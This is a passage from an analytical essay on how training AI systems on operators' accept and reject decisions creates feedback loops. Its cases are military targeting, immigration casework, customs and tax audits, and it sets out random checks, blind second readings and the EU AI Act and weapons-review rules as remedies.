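An engineer could break this pattern in an afternoon by talking to the analysts. If the software kept a separate list of everything the model flagged, with the pictures, the data team might also recover the 300 rejections by removing the 700 acceptances from the 1,000 flags. This works only if the analysts answered every flag, because otherwise unreviewed flags would count as rejections too.

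### Signs of change since 2021

Colonel Yoav's lecture gives some evidence that officers' judgements did reach the algorithms. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* quotes him describing the use of officers' "feedback to improve the algorithm". He also said the unit had updated its systems 150 times in ten days during the May 2021 war.

He and the American officers were talking about the same war, and their accounts can both be true. Officers may have corrected the software's results during the fighting even though the military had not kept a record of its older rejections. He did not say whether the feedback included rejections or whether any of the 150 updates involved retraining. Some updates may have been repairs, since he said that the platforms "go crazy with a lot of edge cases during wartime".

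Since the attack of 7 October 2023, Unit 8200 has tried to recruit more Arabic-speaking analysts, including some whose job is to evaluate and criticise AI systems, according to Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, a summary of The Washington Post's investigation. This suggests that the military wants more informed disagreement with its software. Neither account mentions whether the military now keeps records of rejected targets, which those analysts could use to test the systems.

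Even a recorded rejection is of little use if nobody knows what produced the recommendation. Israeli analysts could double-click on an AI prediction to see the information behind it. But intelligence reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or AI, according to former officials quoted by the NZ Herald. "Everything was treated as the same," said one, who was not sure that even the person preparing the report knew the difference.

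Suppose a report contains 60 findings from software and 40 from analysts, and a commander rejects 20 of the 100. If the report does not give the origin of each finding, the software could have produced anywhere from none to all 20 of the rejected findings, so its rejection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 33%. The Israeli military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, made the human-led process more accurate. That may be true, but checking it would require knowing which findings came from the tools.

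The reorganisation of Unit 8200 may also have closed a channel for dissent that did not depend on forms. Junior analysts had been free to bypass their immediate bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning". They said this helped explain why an experienced analyst who had found Hamas' plans for breaching the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. This is their interpretation, and the failure probably had many causes. A button for rejecting targets would not have helped the analyst, because she was warning about a threat that others had underrated.

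The NZ Herald reports that the unit also removed several leaders considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not focus on data mining. JINSA says, in a passage about getting intelligence units to share data, that the military disbanded "ineffective or recalcitrant" ones. A unit that hoards intelligence may well deserve to be broken up, and neither account shows that anyone lost a post for rejecting a recommendation. But if the people who leave are those most inclined to object, their disagreement will be missing from the data, as it is when sceptical analysts switch the tool off.

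### IPIC asks for reasons only when staff reject

A form can allow disagreement but still discourage it. IPIC is a tool that recommends immigration cases for action to Home Office staff. According to Privacy International, which obtained training materials for the tool, officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

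There is a sensible case for requiring a reason. A note that someone has a pending appeal might help whoever maintains the rules find out what went wrong, whereas a bare "reject" does not. The requirement may also stop staff from rejecting difficult cases just to clear a queue, but it makes disagreeing slower. If an official doubts 100 recommendations in 1,000 and each explanation takes three minutes, explaining the rejections takes five hours. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, requiring people to type corrections led them to let more errors through.

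Because the time limits differ, an official who rejects a recommendation and later decides it was right has longer to change the answer than one who accepts a recommendation and later finds a medical report that makes the action inappropriate. The Home Office may have had a practical reason for this, since an accepted case moves on to the next stage while a rejected one stays where it is. But if the deadline passes, IPIC's record of the decision will not include the official's later doubt.

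The Home Office disputes that staff are under pressure to agree. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it says that it encourages them to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. The lack of targets matters because a target for acceptances would discourage dissent far more than a text box does. The Home Office defines "accept" as meaning that the action is appropriate and "reject" as meaning that it is not, so an official who can't tell has no answer to give.

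The department also checks a random sample of data from its features or rules every year. If the checkers examine the underlying cases afresh, they could find wrong recommendations that officials doubted but accepted, which click logs would not reveal.

In August 2025 Privacy International sent the regulator a 94-page complaint about IPIC and a second tool. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Comparing acceptance rates with and without the required explanation would be a good test of this claim. If IPIC is indeed not trained, the main risk is that caseworkers accept recommendations they doubt, so the people who write its rules see too few rejections and leave a bad rule in place.

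### Mistaken rejections and named dissenters

Keeping every rejection is also risky, because operators can be wrong when they disagree with the system, as the crew of the USS Vincennes were. If a data team treats mistaken rejections as correct, it will train the model to make the same mistakes.

Occasional mistakes by analysts do limited damage. In the launcher example, suppose the analysts had wrongly rejected 10% of the real launchers and wrongly accepted 20% of the pumps. On open ground, 83% of the flagged objects would be labelled "launcher", compared with 48% beside canals. This contrast is weaker than the true one (90% against 40%), but deleting the rejections would remove it entirely. Analysts also make mistakes when they accept flagged objects, yet few organisations would delete the acceptances for that reason.

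Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the enemy disguised its launchers as pumps and fooled every analyst, training on the analysts' rejections would teach the model to ignore the disguised launchers. Deleting the rejections would at least leave the model flagging them. This is a good reason not to turn rejections into labels automatically, but it doesn't justify destroying them, because a team that keeps the pictures can correct the labels when someone discovers the trick.

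The Helios figures suggest that frontline objections are often right. Officers reported over 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office removed about 5,000 incorrect records. But the two numbers may not match one to one, and an officer facing a traveller has better evidence than an analyst looking at a dark picture.

When an analyst rejects someone as a target, keeping the record also leaves that person in a military database, where a later search could bring him up again. The data team can leave out his name, since training needs only the recorded facts and the analyst's decision. But a detailed history of his calls and movements may identify him anyway, so deletion may be the better choice for some kinds of data.

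If the log attaches a name to every rejection, a supervisor can see who is slowing down the queue. An analyst who expects trouble may then click "accept", and her objection will go unrecorded. The organisation could replace names with code numbers, which would still let a data team see whether 50 rejections came from 50 people or from one. In a team of five, though, everyone will soon know whose number is whose, and a written reason may identify an analyst even sooner.

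Complete anonymity would make mistaken strikes harder to investigate, because investigators need to know who approved the target and who objected. An analyst whose supervisor overruled her may also be glad that her name is on the rejection. The organisation therefore has to keep the names, but it can withhold them from the people who decide analysts' postings.

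## Ways to correct the loop, and what the law requires

An organisation can weaken a feedback loop by changing which cases people examine, what operators see when they judge a case, or which records the data team uses. No single remedy fixes every failure. For example, random checks don't stop operators from accepting recommendations without reading them, and a second opinion on flagged cases can't uncover the cases the model missed.

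### How many random checks

Random checks address selective labels. The organisation randomly selects cases the model did not flag and examines them as thoroughly as flagged ones. The share of true cases in this sample is then a fair estimate of the share among all unflagged cases.

The usual formula for the number of checks is

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

where p is the expected rate, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the organisation needs 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01², or about 750 checks.

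The agency in an earlier example had 10,000 cases, flagged 1,000 and confirmed 300. Its records were consistent with a recall of 25% to 87%. If it checks 750 of the other 9,000 cases and finds 15 true ones, it can estimate that roughly 1% to 3% of the 9,000 are true. That means it missed between 90 and 270 true cases, so recall is between 53% and 77%. The range is still wide, but halving the margin of error would take four times as many checks.

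Rare offences are harder to measure. If one unflagged container in 1,000 holds drugs, 750 checks will probably find one or none. Finding none would show only that the rate is likely to be below 0.4%. In a port with a million unflagged containers, up to 4,000 could still hold drugs.

The checks also supply training labels. Each of the 750 cases represents 12 unflagged ones, so the data team gives it a weight of 12. The weighting that corrects the urn model works on the same principle.

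The main harm is to the 735 people whom the agency investigates without finding anything. The checks also miss whatever investigators can't find, so a compartment that no search finds will count as empty in both groups. An inspector who knows that a container was chosen at random may also search it less carefully, which is a good reason to mix random cases into the ordinary queue without marking them, as DWP does.

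A softer version replaces the threshold with a weighted lottery. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* recommends that insurers choose claims with a probability proportional to the model's estimate of fraud. If one claim scores 0.5 and nine others score 0.05 each, an insurer choosing one claim to investigate would pick the suspicious one about 53% of the time and one of the others about 47% of the time. The insurer investigates fewer suspicious claims in the short run but learns more about ordinary ones.

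### Random inspections in customs

Many customs offices already inspect a few goods at random. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) tested whether random inspection is worthwhile, using several years of import declarations from three African countries that they call M, N and T. Officers there had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers knew the results even for goods that a selective system would have let through.

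The researchers simulated a service that starts with a month of data and cuts its inspections, over several weeks, from all goods to 10%. Each week a model chose what to inspect, and the researchers retrained it on the results. One version inspected only the goods with the highest scores, while another made a tenth of its inspections on goods drawn at random. The table gives the extra duty each version collected, as a share of what a perfect choice of goods would have brought in.

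| Country | Highest scores only | 90% highest scores, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the version without random inspections ended up doing little better than choosing every item at random, which collected 11.1%. The random inspections covered only 1% of imports and could have found little duty themselves, so nearly all of the gain came from what the model learned from them. Trade in T had changed a good deal; for one group of goods, the main source shifted within a few years from two countries to a third. The researchers also tried more sophisticated ways of choosing informative goods, but the best of them collected 57.7%, barely more than the version with random inspections.

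A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), found that the best share of inspections to choose at random varied by country. The study added a fourth country, C, and used a different model. The best share was 20% in C, 10% in T, and zero in M and N. In C, random inspections lowered performance at first and improved it only from 2018.

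A customs service can't know in advance which of these countries it resembles. Mai and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the random share each week, based on how much incoming goods differ from recent ones and how well earlier shares worked. In T, this method collected 13.2% of the available revenue on goods from new importers, compared with 1.1% for a system that inspected only high scores. In M, where trade was stable and random inspections turned out to be unnecessary, it lowered precision in the last six months from 96% of the achievable level to 87%.

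Both studies replayed old declarations, so smugglers could not react to the new pattern of inspections. The studies also share data from three countries, so T's collapse counts as only one finding.

### Random audits in American tax

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept the results of its targeted work out of the model that does the targeting. According to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, it audits about 15,000 tax returns a year chosen by a lottery within groups of taxpayers, and auditors go through each almost line by line. Those audits train a scoring system that helps select returns for ordinary audits. The results of ordinary audits do not train it. (They do influence how the IRS divides taxpayers into groups for the lottery, but the agency can correct for that because it knows each group's chance of selection.)

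Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one programme could both collect money and measure how much tax people underpay. They ran a simulation that used random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results after a delay. They tested each method on 20 different subsets of the data.

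| How the algorithm chose returns | Extra tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share | $41.3m | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Lottery weighted by risk | $41.5m | 0.4% | 37.6% |

The differences in revenue between the last three methods are within chance. A model retrained only on the returns it had selected therefore kept finding underpaid tax, unlike the customs model in country T. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the returns varied enough from year to year to keep the model learning, and warn that this may not hold in a larger population. But the model's estimate of how much tax everyone underpays was less accurate, so an agency could be good at choosing whom to audit and still be badly wrong about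 the people it doesn't audit.

The weighted lottery sorts returns into bands by predicted underpayment, draws more often from the high bands and picks at random within each band. Its errors nearly cancelled out over the 20 runs, but individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31%, compared with 9% for the method that used only the highest predictions.

The researchers found that adding non-random data improved predictions, so the IRS probably gives up some accuracy to keep its training data independent. Random audits also burden honest people. More than half of the random audits in the simulation turned up less than $200. Henderson and colleagues report that the number of random audits has been falling and that there is pressure to cut it further.

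### Second readings and fuller records

In a blind second reading, another operator judges a sample of cases without seeing the score, the suggested category or the first operator's answer. This addresses both anchoring and unread acceptance. In the earlier example, operators accepted 940 recommendations, most of them unread, and 240 of those were wrong. If a second analyst reads 100 of the accepted cases and judges correctly, she will reject about 26, give or take nine. That is enough to show that the 94% acceptance rate overstates the model's precision. Her queue should also include unflagged cases, because otherwise she will soon work out that the software flagged everything in it.

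The second reading doubles the labour on each sampled case and misses errors that both readers make. If each reader overlooks one error in five for unrelated reasons, both will overlook only one in 25. But if they overlook errors because the picture is dark, or because both have the same mistaken idea of a combatant, the second reading may catch almost none of these errors. A reader who has worked with the model for a year may also have come to make the same errors as the model.

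Another weakness is that a database of final answers can't show whether each answer came from the operator or the model. Storing the model's suggestion beside the operator's own answer addresses this. The form would ask the operator for her answer before showing her the suggestion, then let her change it. If she enters "tool", sees "armed person" and switches, the record keeps all three steps, along with the model's score and version. The data team can then train on her first answer, while her final answer decides the case.

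Recording an operator's answer both before and after she sees the model's suggestion takes a little longer, so a busy unit might do it for one case in ten. If the screen shows the suggestion first, the unit can measure how often she agreed with it but not what she would have thought alone. Her first answers are not always better labels than her final ones, since the model sometimes detects something she missed. A sample of cases with known answers would show which to prefer.

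Keeping rejections preserves operators' disagreement with the model, and recording the reasons prevents the data team from misreading them. A short menu could separate "wrong object", "right object but not a lawful target", "no time or resources" and "cannot tell". Only "wrong object" is evidence against a model that recognises objects. To avoid making rejection slower than acceptance, as IPIC does, the software could ask for a reason in a random tenth of acceptances and a random tenth of rejections. The record will still omit any launcher that the model never flagged, and some rejections will be mistaken.

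Finally, the team needs test data kept free of operator feedback. Otherwise the model's score can rise even if its answers don't improve, as GPT-4's did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. The team draws cases at random, has people label them without seeing the model's output, and stores them where the training script can't read them.

Those labels are expensive, and the team can't train on them. Test cases also need replacing as the world changes, though reference cases for detecting label drift must stay the same. Repeated use makes test cases less reliable too. Suppose a team tests 50 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 750 cases and keeps the one that scores best. By luck alone, that version could look about three percentage points better than it is.

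### When nobody may act at random

Unlike a port, which can open containers at random, an army can't strike a house at random to find out who was inside, and an immigration service can't detain people to complete its data. Both need labels that don't depend on acting against someone.

They can review evidence they already hold. Analysts would draw a random sample of unflagged and rejected cases from the archive and study each recording more closely than the original operator had time to. The sample-size formula still applies. But in many cases the analysts won't be able to tell whether the recording shows a target. If they find 15 launchers in 750 unflagged clips and can't decide about another 60, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, and a team that leaves out the 60 without saying so will report about 2%.

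The labels from such a review have the usual weaknesses of review labels. Reviewers can find a launcher that was visible but overlooked, but not one under a roof, and they can learn little about what a person intended. The archive is also not a random sample of the territory. If drones have spent most of their time over places the model flagged, footage of other places will be scarce, and drawing clips at random won't fix that. Sending some surveillance flights to randomly chosen areas would help, and watching an area is less harmful than striking it. In policing, though, random surveillance would mean watching people who are not suspected of anything, which may be unlawful and is certainly hard to justify.

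Public information offers another way to check targets without harming anyone. The Straits Times reports that several targeting experts would like software to compare military target lists with public sites such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. This might have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab. It would help less where maps are poor or a new building has no sign.

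Independent investigations of civilian harm can provide labels for errors if someone can match the strike to the recommendation and the version of the model that produced it. A confirmed finding that the "fighters" in a van were farm workers is valuable to a data team because it identifies a mistake that every earlier check missed. The investigators would need to record separately who the people were, what the operator could have known and whether the strike was lawful, for the same reasons that "destroyed" was a poor label.

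The absence of a finding means much less. Suppose a force has killed the wrong people in 50 of 1,000 strikes, and investigators have confirmed 20 of these. If the data team labels the other 980 strikes correct, 30 of those labels will be wrong, and the recorded error rate will be 2% instead of 5%. Investigators hear mostly about strikes that left witnesses, in places where people have phones and someone to report to. They also learn nothing about the threats that a model failed to find.

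The force could reduce the first problem by choosing strikes at random for a full investigation, whether or not anyone had complained. The random selection would take place after the strikes and decide only whom to interview. For a force that carries out many thousands of strikes, estimating an error rate of 5% to within two percentage points would take about 460 investigations. That is a lot of work, much of it on ground the enemy may hold, and the evidence may be gone by the time investigators arrive. Still, a random sample of even 50 strikes would give a better estimate of the overall error rate than several hundred complaints.

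An immigration agency with more valid warrants than officers could also choose at random which ones to carry out first. Each visit would be lawful in its own right. The results would show how accurate the addresses were across all the warrants, but nothing about people for whom no warrant exists, and it would be wrong to issue warrants to fill that gap.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning once in use must remove or minimise the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loop that remains. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats these loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives come to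 differ from the data it was trained on.

The wording suits a model that updates itself every day, but it is harder to apply to the batch retraining that most organisations seem to use, because a developer could argue that each retrained version is a new, fixed model. Article 10 partly closes that gap by requiring developers to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs, however often they retrain. But neither article mentions random checks or specifies how many there should be.

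Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can automatically log events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system performs. It does not require software to store an operator's first answer or her reasons, so an organisation could comply and still lose most records of dissent. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so a team that retrains once a year could lawfully have deleted half the year's logs before retraining.

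Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest requirement, given how many of the errors in the earlier experiments came from the layout of the form and the pace of work. The Act's closest equivalent to a second reading is a rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule allows both of them to see the system's answer before judging, and lawmakers can waive it for police, border and asylum work.

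None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the amendment delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists migration systems under the same date. Systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028.

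Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on use, a targeting tool that an army passed on to a police force would no longer be excluded. The Act's text, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers companies outside the EU that sell systems there. An American company would have to meet the high-risk rules for immigration software it sold in France, but not for the same software sold to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

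Some civilian systems also avoid the Act's high-risk requirements. A developer can argue that its software only does preparatory work for a human assessment and so is not high-risk. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a copy of the relevant chapter, shows that this argument fails if the system profiles people, as a tool that ranks benefit claimants or visa applicants would. Under the Act's preamble, customs and tax models that support administrative work do not count as law enforcement, so the agencies with the best evidence for random checks may have the weakest legal duty to carry them out.

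Developers must monitor their systems after sale, partly to catch problems in those that keep learning. But according to the AI Act Explorer, this monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces. The exclusion is reasonable, since a company has no business reading about live investigations, but it may also keep the company that retrains the model from seeing the cases in which the model was wrong.

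### Reviewing a weapon after retraining

Military systems come under different rules. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The protocol was written long before weapons could be retrained, so lawyers have to decide when retraining turns an existing system into a new weapon.

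The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if a modification alters its function. A drone that starts to attack pickup trucks needs a new review under this test, but one that learns to recognise the same tanks in snow probably doesn't. The test only works if someone notices the change. If operators gradually widen the category "armed person" and the data team retrains the model on their answers, the weapon may attack different people even though its stated function is the same.

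On a stricter view, any retraining calls for a new review, because the earlier test results describe a model that no longer exists. The logic is sound, but the requirement would be hard to meet. Unit 8200 said it updated its systems 150 times in ten days, and no legal office could properly review each update. The requirement might also discourage repairs, including ones that would protect civilians.

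A compromise is to approve limits instead of a particular version. Lawyers would set the permitted categories, places and error rates, engineers would test each retrained version against them, and only a version that fell outside them would go back to the lawyers. This works if the test data are independent, but if the tests use operators' acceptances, every version may pass. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires renewed testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

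Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. Some argue that it doesn't, because such software is not a weapon or a means or method of warfare. Others argue that a system which determines whom commanders consider attacking is part of their method of attack. The narrow reading seems inadequate for a system like Maven, whose recommendations can shape a strike even though the software fires nothing.

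According to The Straits Times, the targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

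This shift would affect training data as well as control. An operator who initiates an action leaves a record of a decision, while one who monitors leaves a record only when she steps in to stop something. If a data team then treated the lack of an objection as agreement, the whole system would work like a pre-filled category.

A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 directive, which Lyngaas reported was still in effect in May, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The deadline fell in September, so that wording may no longer be current.

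### What an operator answers for

Suppose an analyst accepts a recommendation in March, and the data team uses her decision as a training label. In September, the retrained model recommends a different man. A commander approves the strike, and the man turns out to have been a farmer carrying a hoe.

The analyst should answer for what she did in March, judged by the evidence and time she had. It is difficult to see how she could answer for September. She never saw the farmer, and she may not have known that her click would train anything. Its effect was also tiny. In the earlier example, 240 of 300 men with farm tools carried the label "armed", and removing one of those labels changes the share from 80% to 79.9%. The harm came from the decision to count unread acceptances as correct answers, and someone else made that decision. (An analyst who knowingly entered false answers in order to mislead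 the model would be in a different position.)

The commander is responsible for the strike. Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, as saying that an investigation into the Minab strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. Lyngaas adds that commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not AI was involved. For a retrained model, they should also know where its labels came from. A commander who hears that analysts accept 94% of the system's recommendations might reasonably trust it, but could not reasonably do so after learning that they read only a fifth of them.

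The Pentagon holds operators and the chain of command responsible, and its new doctrine makes commanders answerable for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area. These rules prevent anyone from blaming the software, but they don't mention the engineers and contractors who choose the training data, who are often the only people who could have known that the labels were unreliable. Under international law, the state is responsible for what its armed forces do regardless of which individual was at fault. This matters for compensation but does not identify who made the mistake.

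The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on organisations. A police force that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it can take on the legal duties of a developer, and retraining the system on its own officers' answers might count as such a modification. Developers can avoid a fresh assessment if they describe planned retraining in the original assessment. That seems sensible for routine updates, but no one can predict, when the plan is approved, how officers' answers will change.

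The form could at least state whether an answer may be used to train a later model, and let operators mark an answer as unsuitable for training without changing the decision in the case. The organisation also needs a list of the labels used to train each version of the model. If the analyst learns in June that the man she accepted in March was carrying a pipe, she can correct the label before September, and the data team can find out which versions were trained on it.
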